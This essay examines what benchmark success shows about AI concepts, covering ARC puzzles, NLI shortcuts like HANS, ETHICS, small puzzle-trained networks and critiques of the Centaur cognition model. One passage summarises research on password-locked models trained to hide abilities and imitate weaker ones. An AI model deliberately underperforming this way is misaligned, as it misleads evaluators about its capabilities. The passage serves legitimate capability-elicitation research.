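Unintended rules still appeared when o3 was given images. In the image runs with Python, about 30% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, slightly more than the 27% in text. This suggests that the colour codes are only part of the explanation. However, the image figure is based on only about 140 correct grids, and o3 could use Python to turn the images back into numbers, so these runs don't cleanly test what happens without colour codes.

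### Replacing the digits with symbols

Replacing the digits is another way to test whether models depend on them. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, a question mark for 1 and a slash for 9. They left the puzzles and solutions otherwise unchanged. They ran GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, twice on both the original and altered versions.

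| Tasks | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points in both runs. The researchers suggest that training on ARC tasks had overfitted it to the usual digits, and that it may have used numerical shortcuts like those they found in the other models. If so, its score with digits overstates how well it would do on the same puzzles in another form.

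The drop has other possible explanations. GPT-5.2 may have recalled some of the published solutions, and the symbols would have made them harder to recall. A language model may also have more trouble keeping track of rows and columns in a block of punctuation. Lewis and Mitchell saw no such drop when they replaced digits with symbols in their matrix problems, but those grids were only three by three.

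A more informative test would keep the digits but change which colour each one stands for. The shuffled digits should be about as easy to read as the originals. A model that removes the top and bottom objects would remove the same objects under every numbering, while one that uses the numerical order of the colour codes would often remove different ones. Testers could run each puzzle under several numberings and give credit only if the answers agreed.

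GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when symbols replaced the familiar digits, so most of its success didn't depend on them. But a rule that doesn't depend on digits can still be unintended. Claude's density rule, for example, would work equally well with symbols.

### Newer models

Beger and colleagues didn't classify the rules of newer models, so their figures may not apply to the models that now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. More reasoning might lead a model to the intended rule more often, or it might give the model more chances to find rules that fit by coincidence. The results for o3 with text input give some support to both possibilities. The table, calculated from the published data, gives the percentage of all 480 items on which o3 stated an intended or unintended rule.

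| o3 with text | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 54 | 21 |
| Medium effort | 55 | 28 |
| Low effort, with Python | 48 | 28 |
| Medium effort, with Python | 57 | 29 |

More reasoning gave o3 more rules that fitted the demonstrations. Almost all of the additional rules were unintended without Python, but most were intended with it. Each row comes from a single run, and o3's rules often changed class between runs, so the trend could be in either direction for later models.

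In the closest follow-up, the PotARCin study, Beger and colleagues had newer models write their rules as Python programs and tested each program on about 300 further instances of the puzzle. A rule that fits three demonstrations by coincidence should usually fail this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it, along with the study's four other tests, on 58% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. So coincidental rules can't account for most of its success on those tasks, although its developers may have trained it on them. This automatic test shows only whether a program gives the right outputs. A program that finds the cells inside a box by tracing paths to the edge would pass, whether or not a rater would class its rule as intended.

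*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) uses ten test grids per task to separate models that have found the rule from those relying on incidental features such as colour. The best model tested solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. The researchers didn't sort the models' stated rules into intended and unintended ones, so it isn't clear how many of these failures came from unintended rules and how many from mistakes in applying the right one. Sorting rules takes a lot of work, and Beger and colleagues know of no objective or automatic way to do it. A language model could do the sorting, but researchers would first have to check that it could recognise the abstractions people have in mind.

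## What success shows after a model is trained on the task

A model that fails a test often passes it after training on similar items. Suppose a language model does badly on the box puzzle, so its developers fine-tune it on 5,000 puzzles in which red cells outside a box disappear. It then solves 95% of new puzzles of this type. The model may have already learned a concept of containment from text, and the training may have led it to apply that concept to grids of digits. Researchers call this elicitation. The training may instead have taught the model the concept. Or it may have taught the four-direction rule or another pattern that holds in these puzzles but not in general.

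The score can't show which of these happened, because developers usually create a test set by randomly setting aside some items before training. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that such a split doesn't systematically test whether a system can apply what it learned to different kinds of cases. If every training puzzle has a single rectangular box, so does every test puzzle, and the four-direction rule solves them all.

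Whether training elicited the concept or taught it doesn't matter if we only want to know whether the model has it now. A child who learned this morning what a haiku is has the concept as much as one who already knew. But the difference matters for *same use* and for what we can conclude about the model before training. A concept of containment learned from text is probably already connected to words like "lid" and "escape", while one learned from 5,000 grids may work only in grids.

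### Sentence inference

The best-documented example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The Stanford dataset SNLI contains about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers were shown the caption of a photograph and asked to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. By 2018, models trained on these pairs classified almost 90% of held-out pairs correctly.

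Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Working out how the two sentences are related requires the premise, so the classifier should have been right about a third of the time. It was right for 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, because the crowd workers had left clues in their wording. For example, an easy way to contradict a caption about someone's activity is to write that the person is sleeping, so "sleeping" was a sign of a contradiction. "Nobody" was another, while general words such as "outdoors" were a sign that the hypothesis followed from the premise.

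In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tried this on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On several of them, models given only the hypothesis did clearly better than always giving the most common answer.

Such partial-input baselines help estimate how likely a system without the concept is to answer correctly. If a model with the concept gets 90% of SNLI pairs right and a system that can't compare the sentences gets 67% right, the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is at most about 1.3 (0.9 / 0.67). Gururangan and colleagues also retested leading models on only the pairs their classifier got wrong. One model's accuracy fell from about 87% on the full SNLI test to about 73% on these pairs.

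These baselines show that a shortcut was available, but not that the full models used it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether they did, using a new test set called HANS. In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that relies on shared words will label the second sentence as implied by the first.

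The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, it was almost always right when the hypothesis followed. When the hypothesis didn't follow, it was right less than 20% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. MultiNLI had few training examples that would have discouraged this error. Among the training pairs in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, the hypothesis followed in 2,158 and did not follow in 261.

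Later work suggests that BERT could tell who had paid whom, despite its low accuracy. Junghyun Min and colleagues (2020) added to the training data a small number of examples in which swapping the subject and object changed the answer. BERT's accuracy on HANS items that depend on word order rose from 28% to 73%. It also improved on constructions that the added examples didn't include, so it probably already represented some of the grammar it needed. The original fine-tuning had brought out a preference for shared words instead.

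Chance can even affect which rule fine-tuning brings out. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the random elements of training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% when they had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The MultiNLI scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

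Newer and larger models do better on HANS, but HANS has been public since 2019, so their developers may have trained them on it or on similar sentence pairs.

### Moral scenarios

A comparable problem arises with ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021). In its commonsense section, a model reads a short first-person account of an action and decides whether the action was clearly wrong. There is an ordinary test set and a harder one made by adversarial filtering, which keeps items that trained classifiers can't easily get right. The filtering is meant to remove items that a system could answer from superficial cues, such as a word that appears mostly in accounts of wrongdoing.

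The table shows accuracy on the commonsense section, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Fine-tuned on ETHICS | Ordinary test | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | yes | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | yes | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | yes | 85.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3 | no, a few examples in the prompt | 73.3% | 66.0% |

BERT did no better than guessing on the filtered items, even though its score of 86.5% on the ordinary test would suggest a fair grasp of everyday morality. GPT-3, the only one of the four models not fine-tuned on ETHICS, did worst on the ordinary test and best on the filtered one. We would expect this if fine-tuning had mainly taught the other models patterns specific to the dataset.

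But filtering exaggerates the effect. Choosing items because classifiers get them wrong will lower the score of any model that resembles those classifiers, even one that uses no superficial cues. Filtering also tends to keep ambiguous or mislabelled items, which people may find harder too. So the filtered scores probably underestimate what the fine-tuned models had learned, while the ordinary scores overestimate it. GPT-3 was also far larger than the other models, which may partly explain why it did better.

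The correct answers in ETHICS come from crowd workers, so models fine-tuned on it were also learning to predict people's judgements. This is much more true of Delphi, which was trained on moral judgements, and Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The next section discusses both models.

### Training on ARC puzzles

Chollet wanted ARC to be a test that nobody could prepare for, but developers now train models on ARC puzzles in several ways. One is test-time training, in which a system keeps learning after it receives the puzzle it must solve. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The system takes the two to four demonstrations of a new puzzle and makes many more by flipping, rotating and recolouring them. It adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine how a network responds to an input) until it can turn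 each demonstration's input into its output, then answers the test input. This takes about 70 seconds per puzzle on one graphics processor. For the next puzzle, the system starts again from the weights it had before this one.

The winning entries in both the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions used test-time training, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. This is fair because the system learns only from demonstrations that every solver receives, and learning efficiently from a few examples counts toward intelligence under Chollet's definition. But test-time training makes it harder to distinguish eliciting from teaching, since part of the learning happens during the test.

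Developers of large commercial models have also trained on the public puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. A correction states that the company had trained it on a mixture of the public training and test sets, and that the reported scores came from unpublished tasks it hadn't been trained on.

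OpenAI trained an early version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). This version scored 75.7% on unpublished tasks when it made six attempts at each and 87.5% when it made 1,024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version OpenAI later released, which it hadn't trained directly on ARC, scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

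The difference may not be due only to the 300 puzzles, because OpenAI had changed much else. The released o3 was a different model, able to read images and adapted for use as a chatbot. It also used much less computing power. At medium effort it returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. The released version had probably also been exposed to ARC indirectly, because the puzzles are public. To find out how much the training contributed, OpenAI would have to test two copies of the same model, one trained on ARC and one not, with the same computing power.

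Even secret test tasks can be too similar to the public ones that developers train on. Chollet and his colleagues argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that models now benefit from this similarity on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether developers intend it or not, though the researchers can't measure how much it helps.

Their main evidence is a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. This strongly suggests that its training data included a lot of material about ARC. It doesn't show that Google deliberately trained the model on ARC puzzles, since people have discussed the puzzles and their colours online for years. It also doesn't show that the model solved the puzzle with a rule it had learned from other ARC puzzles.

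### Networks trained only on puzzles

Very small networks trained only on puzzles, with no text, give a rough idea of how much the puzzles themselves can teach. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, or weights. It produces an answer and then repeatedly revises it. Hu and colleagues' vision model has 18 million parameters and treats each puzzle as a picture to be transformed into another picture. For comparison, the language model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters.

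| System | Parameters | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76 thousand | only the puzzle being solved | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC and ConceptARC puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vision model | 18 million | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| Vision models combined | 73 million | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 60.4% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | mainly text | 15.8% | 1.3% |

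The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is only approximate, because the small networks' ARC-AGI-1 scores are for the public evaluation tasks and DeepSeek's come from ARC Prize's leaderboard. The combined vision models did about as well on ARC-AGI-1 as the average person in an earlier study, who scored 60.2%. So a model can score about 60% on these puzzles without having learned any concept from human language.

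The networks may have learned some human concepts from the puzzles, though. Chollet designed the public training tasks to introduce all the core knowledge a solver needs, so they expose a network to objects, symmetry and containment. Hu and colleagues trained their network on 400 tasks and added 1,000 more demonstrations of each, generated by programs that a person had written to capture the rules. The network learned a separate string of numbers for each task, and tasks with similar rules sometimes ended up with similar strings. Two colouring tasks did, for instance, and so did two that combined patterns by logical rules such as "and" and "or". This suggests that the network had learned something the tasks had in common, but the evidence is a few examples picked from a plot of 400 tasks.

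The networks' designers also built in some human assumptions, which are useful because people who design puzzles share them. Hu and colleagues gave their network a two-dimensional sense of position and trained it to ignore where a pattern is on the grid and how large it is. These and related choices added 27.7 percentage points to its score. Both teams also recoloured the puzzles at random during training, which would make it hard for a network to rely on the numerical order of the colour codes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the ConceptARC study.

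The program that won the 2020 ARC competition was not trained on examples beforehand. It searched for combinations of 142 grid operations that its programmer had written by hand, such as splitting a grid into objects and background. When Moskvichev and colleagues tested it on "inside and outside" in ConceptARC, it got 57% right, far more than GPT-4 did, but any concept of being inside that it had came from its programmer.

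CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is the most extreme case. It starts from random weights for every task, trains on no other tasks, and searches for the most compact description of that task. It can't have learned a concept from language or from a set of training tasks, yet it solves a fifth of the evaluation tasks. Hu and colleagues' network scored 26.4% with test-time training alone, without training on other tasks first. At least some ARC tasks can therefore be solved with very little beyond a good general bias towards simple spatial patterns.

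Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined how the Tiny Recursive Model gets its score. The model normally attempts 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and gives the most common answer. It scored 40% this way, but 29.25% with a single attempt at the unaltered puzzle. Most of the 40% came from the first round of revision, after which the model already scored 38.25%, so the repeated revisions it is named for added little during testing.

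They also found that accuracy fell from 40% to 0% when they replaced the label identifying the puzzle with a blank or random one. They suggest that the label may work like a key that retrieves a stored program for that puzzle.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because the model doesn't receive the demonstrations when it answers. It learns from them during training and stores what it learns about each puzzle under that puzzle's label. Without the right label, it has an input grid and no indication of what to do with it, and a person in that position would also score about 0%. But the result does show that the model can't solve a new puzzle without further training, whereas a person who has understood "inside" can apply it immediately to a puzzle they have never seen.

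We can learn less from the small networks about the current leading language models, which score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The small networks in the table scored at most 11%, so what they learned isn't enough for most of those tasks. ARC testers could give less weight to tasks that a small network solves, just as Gururangan and colleagues set aside the sentence pairs that their simple classifier had solved. A model's success on the remaining tasks would be better evidence that it used something more than what is easily learned from the puzzles.

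### Comparing with random weights and false answers

The most direct way to find out what pretraining contributed is to train two copies of a network on the same examples, one starting from its pretrained weights and the other from random weights. If both do equally well, success after training is no evidence that the pretrained copy already had the concept. If the pretrained copy does much better, pretraining must have helped, but not necessarily by teaching the concept. The pretrained copy may just have been better at tracking rows and columns in a block of digits.

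Another control is to shuffle the answers in the training data, so that each item comes with the answer to some other item. A large enough network can still memorise these items, but it should do no better than guessing on new ones. If it does better, it is getting the solutions from something other than the training answers.

If a model performs nearly as well with shuffled answers as with correct ones, the answers can't have taught it the concept. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues put examples in models' prompts without changing the weights, and found that replacing the correct answers with random ones lowered accuracy only slightly in many classification tasks. The models seem to have picked up the kind of question and the form of the answer from the examples, and relied on pretraining for the rest. But a model fine-tuned for long enough on false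 answers would start to learn them.

### How many examples a model needs

A model that already has a concept should need fewer examples to apply it to a new task than one that has to learn it. The table below gives invented results for a network that receives a picture of a red dot and one rectangular blue outline and decides whether the dot is inside. The last column gives the results when the researchers instead sort the same pictures by an arbitrary rule, such as whether the dot's column number plus the outline's width is more than nine.

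| Training examples | Pretrained weights, "inside" | Random weights, "inside" | Pretrained weights, arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 91% | 51% | 52% |
| 100 | 95% | 56% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 78% | 81% |
| 20,000 | 97% | 96% | 96% |

The three differ in their scores after 16 examples but not after 20,000, so a researcher who reported only the later scores would miss the difference. Sixteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities. If the pretrained network had started with a billion rules (about 2^30) that it treated as equally likely, 16 answers would still have left about 2^14 = 16,384 of them, most of them useless on new pictures. To reach 91%, it must have strongly favoured a small number of rules from the start, including one that gives the right answer on most of these pictures.

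The other columns rule out two alternative explanations. The network with random weights learned slowly, so the task isn't so easy that any network would learn it from 16 examples. The pretrained network also learned the arbitrary rule slowly, so it doesn't learn every rule about these pictures quickly. Together, the three curves are evidence that training elicited the concept rather than taught it.

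But they don't show what training elicited. Each picture has a single rectangular outline, so the four-direction rule gives the same answers as the concept of being inside. If pretraining had taught the network to detect blue on every side but nothing closer to containment, its curve would be identical. If the researchers then surrounded dots with four separate boxes and the network classified them as inside 88% of the time, we would conclude that the 16 examples had elicited the four-direction rule.

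Slow learning is also hard to interpret. A model may have the concept but need many examples to learn to read the pictures or give its answer in the right format. Or it may have only parts of the concept, such as closed outlines and relative position, and need training to put them together. This second case is probably common, and it isn't obvious whether to call it eliciting or teaching.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. The researchers therefore knew that the models already had these abilities. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations without the password was often enough to fully restore a hidden ability, and it sometimes restored other abilities that the demonstrations didn't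 involve. This supports treating success after training on a few examples as a sign that the model already had the ability, although an ability that researchers have recently hidden may be easier to bring back than one that a model has never used.

### Training data that leaves two rules open

Researchers can find out which rule a model favours by training it on examples that fit two rules equally well, then testing it on cases where the rules disagree. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues did this with 20 tasks about English sentences. For example, every training sentence with one label might have its main verb in the "-ing" form and contain the word "the", while every sentence with the other label has neither feature. A model can get all the training sentences right by learning either the grammatical rule (the verb form) or the superficial one (the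 word "the"). The test sentences have only one of the two features.

The researchers compared the standard version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with versions that had less pretraining. The standard version was pretrained on about 30 billion words, and the others on a million to a billion. Even the versions with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rules when the training data left no alternative. When the data fit both grammatical and superficial rules, they mostly used the superficial ones. Only the standard version used the grammatical rules with some regularity. A model can therefore represent a concept long before it has any tendency to rely on it.

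In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which rule a model will use. They measured how easily a simple classifier could extract each feature from the pretrained model's representations, and how much evidence the training data gave against the superficial rule. Both measures helped predict which rule the model used. When the intended feature was harder to extract than the superficial one, the model needed more counterexamples before it used the intended feature. This fits the results on HANS, because word overlap is presumably easier to extract than who did what to whom, and MultiNLI contained few counterexamples.

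We could apply the same method to containment by training a model only on single boxes and testing it on dots surrounded by four boxes. If a pretrained copy answered as people do and a copy with random weights followed the four-direction rule, the preference for containment would have come from pretraining. This would be much better evidence than a high score on single boxes, because both rules fit the training data equally well. The test would still compare only two rules, and the model might be using a third that gives the same answers as people on four boxes.

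### Transfer to other formats

If fine-tuning on grids elicits or teaches a general concept of containment, the model should also get better at other tasks that involve containment, such as predicting whether a coin falls out of a cup with a lid when someone turns it over. Learning a pattern specific to the grids wouldn't help with the cup. Researchers have to measure performance on the second task both before and after fine-tuning, since the model may have been able to answer questions about cups all along.

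The tasks also have to be new to the model. ConceptARC would have been a reasonable transfer test for the Tiny Recursive Model, but Jolicoeur-Martineau included its 160 tasks in the training data. PotARCin offers a limited test of this kind, because its five uses of a rule keep the same grids but change what the solver has to do with the rule. Beger and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly trained o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which makes Claude's low score across all five uses more striking. Training on output grids may help a model produce output grids more than it helps with the other uses, but we can't tell without scores from before the training.

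A model may also fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to the concept. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, the highest score on that version at the time. The three versions differ in more than format, since ARC-AGI-3 also requires a solver to explore, plan, remember what it has tried and work out the goal. A model could be bad at all of these and still understand objects and containment well.

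## What success shows after a model is trained on people's answers

Researchers can also train a model on the answers people gave, including the wrong ones. Suppose 100 people solve a set of box puzzles and researchers record every output grid. When a box has a gap in one wall, 60 people treat it as open and 40 as closed. In large grids, some people overlook a red cell in a corner. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns to treat the box as open about 60% of the time and sometimes to miss the red cell, whereas a model fine-tuned on the official solutions learns to produce a single correct grid for each puzzle.

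The second model will seem much more human. Researchers sometimes treat a match with people's hesitations and mistakes as better evidence of a humanlike mind than a high score, because there are many ways to get correct answers, while those particular hesitations and mistakes seem to come from the way people think. This argument is reasonable if a model develops the human pattern without being trained on it. But fine-tuning on people's answers gives a model that pattern, so the model could reproduce it without having the concept. The training makes a match more likely whether or not a model has the concept, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

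A match between the model's answers and people's can still be informative on cases unlike those in the training data. This debate has centred on Centaur, which predicts choices in psychology experiments, and Delphi, which predicts moral judgements.

### How Centaur was built

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025) introduced the model Centaur and its training data, Psych-101. Psych-101 covers 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text containing the instructions, what the participant saw and which keys they pressed. In one experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines and see how many points they win. In others, they memorise letters, predict the weather from tarot cards, or pick the odd one out of three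 objects.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it by low-rank adaptation. This method leaves the original weights W of each layer fixed and adds a small trainable correction:

output = XW + α X L₁ L₂

X is the layer's input and α sets the size of the correction. L₁ and L₂ are narrow matrices that share a dimension of only 8, so they contain few numbers. The added weights equaled 0.15% of the number already in Llama. Training adjusted them only to raise the probability of the key the participant pressed next, given everything earlier in the session.

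### How the researchers measured fit

The measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, the model gives a probability to every available key, and its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the key the person pressed. With two keys, the penalties look like this:

| Probability given to the key the person pressed | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 |
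| 0.5 (guessing) | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. It measures how well a model predicts people's answers, not whether it knows the correct ones. Suppose people choose the better of two slot machines 70% of the time. A model that always gives the better machine a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61. A model that gives it 0.95 scores 0.93, which is worse than guessing, even though it correctly identifies the better machine.

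Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.44 on average, where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists developed for particular tasks. A score of 0.44 means giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

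Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, but here each model had one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur, however, could use a participant's earlier choices to adapt to someone who was unusually cautious or liked to alternate.

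### What the held-out tests covered

Predicting how new participants will behave in an experiment the model was trained on is a weak test, because they tend to behave like the participants in the training data. The researchers therefore also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101.

| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt with magic carpets | cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
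| Maggie's farm | number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Law-school logic questions | domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first test uses the two-step task, in which a participant chooses a vehicle to one of two places, then makes a second choice there to look for a reward. Psych-101 has versions with spaceships but none with carpets. Maggie's farm has three options, while the experiments in Psych-101 have two or more than three. The cognitive model did badly on Maggie's farm, but its parameters came from a two-option task. Guessing among three options would score 1.10. For the logic questions, the researchers deliberately left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data.

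Centaur fitted people's behaviour significantly better than Llama on five of six further tests, which included moral decisions and economic games. The Centaur paper counts moral decisions as absent from Psych-101, but *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, a press release from the lead researchers' institute, Helmholtz Munich, lists moral dilemmas among the behaviours the dataset covers.

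Centaur also helped predict how long people took to respond, which it had not been trained to do. People were slower when Centaur divided its probability more evenly between the options. A statistical analysis using this measure explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama and 77% using the cognitive models. But people generally take longer over close choices, so any model that predicts choices well should also predict response times fairly well.

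The last test used brain scans of 94 people performing the two-step task. The researchers fitted a linear formula to predict activity in each brain region from Centaur's internal states, then tested it on scans they had not used for fitting. Centaur's states predicted the activity better than Llama's. The predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the hand participants used to press the keys. As the researchers acknowledge, Centaur's success there may just reflect how well it predicts key presses. In a second study, of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny and barely significant (p = 0.045).

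Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They call it a foundation model of human cognition and a step towards a unified theory, and say the next step is to translate it into such a theory. They are making a claim about behaviour and hope it will lead to a theory, which is different from claiming that Centaur has the concepts its participants used.

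### Predicting choices without the task

Xie and Zhu (2025) argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur may not need the task to predict people's choices. If it predicts choices by understanding the task, it should do much worse when the task is missing. They removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the cognitive models did.

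Centaur might have used the rest of the text to work out what was missing, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further and changed the text in three ways for the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best. One version removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial. Another replaced the instructions with an order to always output J, whatever came before or after. The third contained only the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

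Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two versions, but on only two of the four when given just the key presses. It always did best with the original text, so it was using some of the information that the changes removed. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as how often people repeat or alternate their choices.

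The first two versions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In one of the tasks, a participant decides whether to plant trees in two gardens, and the record of each trial gives the leafiness of the tree, the key the participant pressed and the points planting would have earned. A person could work out most of the task from a few such lines. The instruction to output J is also an odd test for a model trained to predict. If a transcript contains that instruction and then shows the participant pressing other keys, the sensible prediction is that the participant will keep ignoring it.

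The result with only key presses is much harder to explain away. On two tasks, Centaur used only a participant's earlier choices and still predicted later ones better than cognitive models that had access to the task itself. Beating those models therefore can't show that Centaur understood the trees or the rewards.

The *Nature* paper contains similar evidence. For two experiments, Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling, the best fit that should be possible given how inconsistently people answer the same question. Centaur exceeded this ceiling by using patterns across a participant's choices that the estimate ignored. When it had to predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the cognitive models and reached about half the ceiling. Centaur had trained on whole sessions, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered its performance. But in these two experiments,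 its advantage over the cognitive models seems to have come from seeing the participants' earlier choices.

### Predicting choices and generating them

All these tests gave Centaur a record of what a person had done so far. A harder test is to have Centaur do the experiment itself, so that each choice depends on its own earlier choices.

Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a task involving two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and halfway through 100 trials the odds swap without warning. Suppose a participant chooses the first machine until a few trials after the swap, then changes to the second and stays with it. A rule that predicts each choice will repeat the previous one gets 98 of the final 99 choices right. But when the rule makes its own choices, it never changes machines, so it doesn't reproduce the one behaviour the task was designed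 to measure.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task 32 times. On average it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. The original Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting choices. The choices both models had to predict came from a simple learning formula rather than people, so this part of the study doesn't measure fit to humans. It does suggest that fine-tuning on human choices made Llama better at continuing a record of behaviour but worse at learning from rewards. This is probably because Centaur always had real human choices to continue during training. People tend to repeat choices that work, so Centaur could often predict the next choice by copying the last one, which made tracking the rewards less necessary.

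In the second task, participants had either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People with six choices explore more at first, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur didn't show this effect, although the experiment was in its training data. The third task, which was not in Psych-101, was a card-sorting test in which the player has to discover a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, and a model built for the test was better than Centaur at both predicting and generating choices.

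These results partly conflict with those of Binz and colleagues, who also let Centaur generate its own choices. On the task with one or six free choices, they found that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. On the two-step task, its simulated participants varied in their learning strategies as real ones do. Centaur can match people's average score with a different pattern of choices, which may explain part of the conflict, but the two studies' findings about how Centaur explores also seem to conflict.

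Critics quoted by Science (2025) raised simpler objections, including that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. The digits stay in the text Centaur receives, so it doesn't face the memory limit that the experiment measures in people. This mismatch in recall therefore doesn't reflect a difference in concepts.

Other simulated participants have also shown effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of language models with people in 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Both figures are the highest across several models. If one model had both rates, an effect in its answers would be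 almost no evidence of whether people show it. Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement in one setting can't guarantee agreement in a related one, and they cite the claim about "any experiment" as an especially broad generalisation.

### The charge that Centaur offers no theory

Some critics would object even if Centaur simulated people perfectly. Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without any cognition in it. They add that Centaur's developers toned down their claims between the 2024 preprint and the published paper.

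Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, develop this into a method, LAPITHS, for assessing such claims. It targets what they call the ascription fallacy, which is inferring that a system works as humans do because it gives human answers. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, for example, but by different mechanisms. They argue that it is easy to make this mistake about Centaur because its developers trained it to agree with people, so we should expect agreement whatever goes on inside it.

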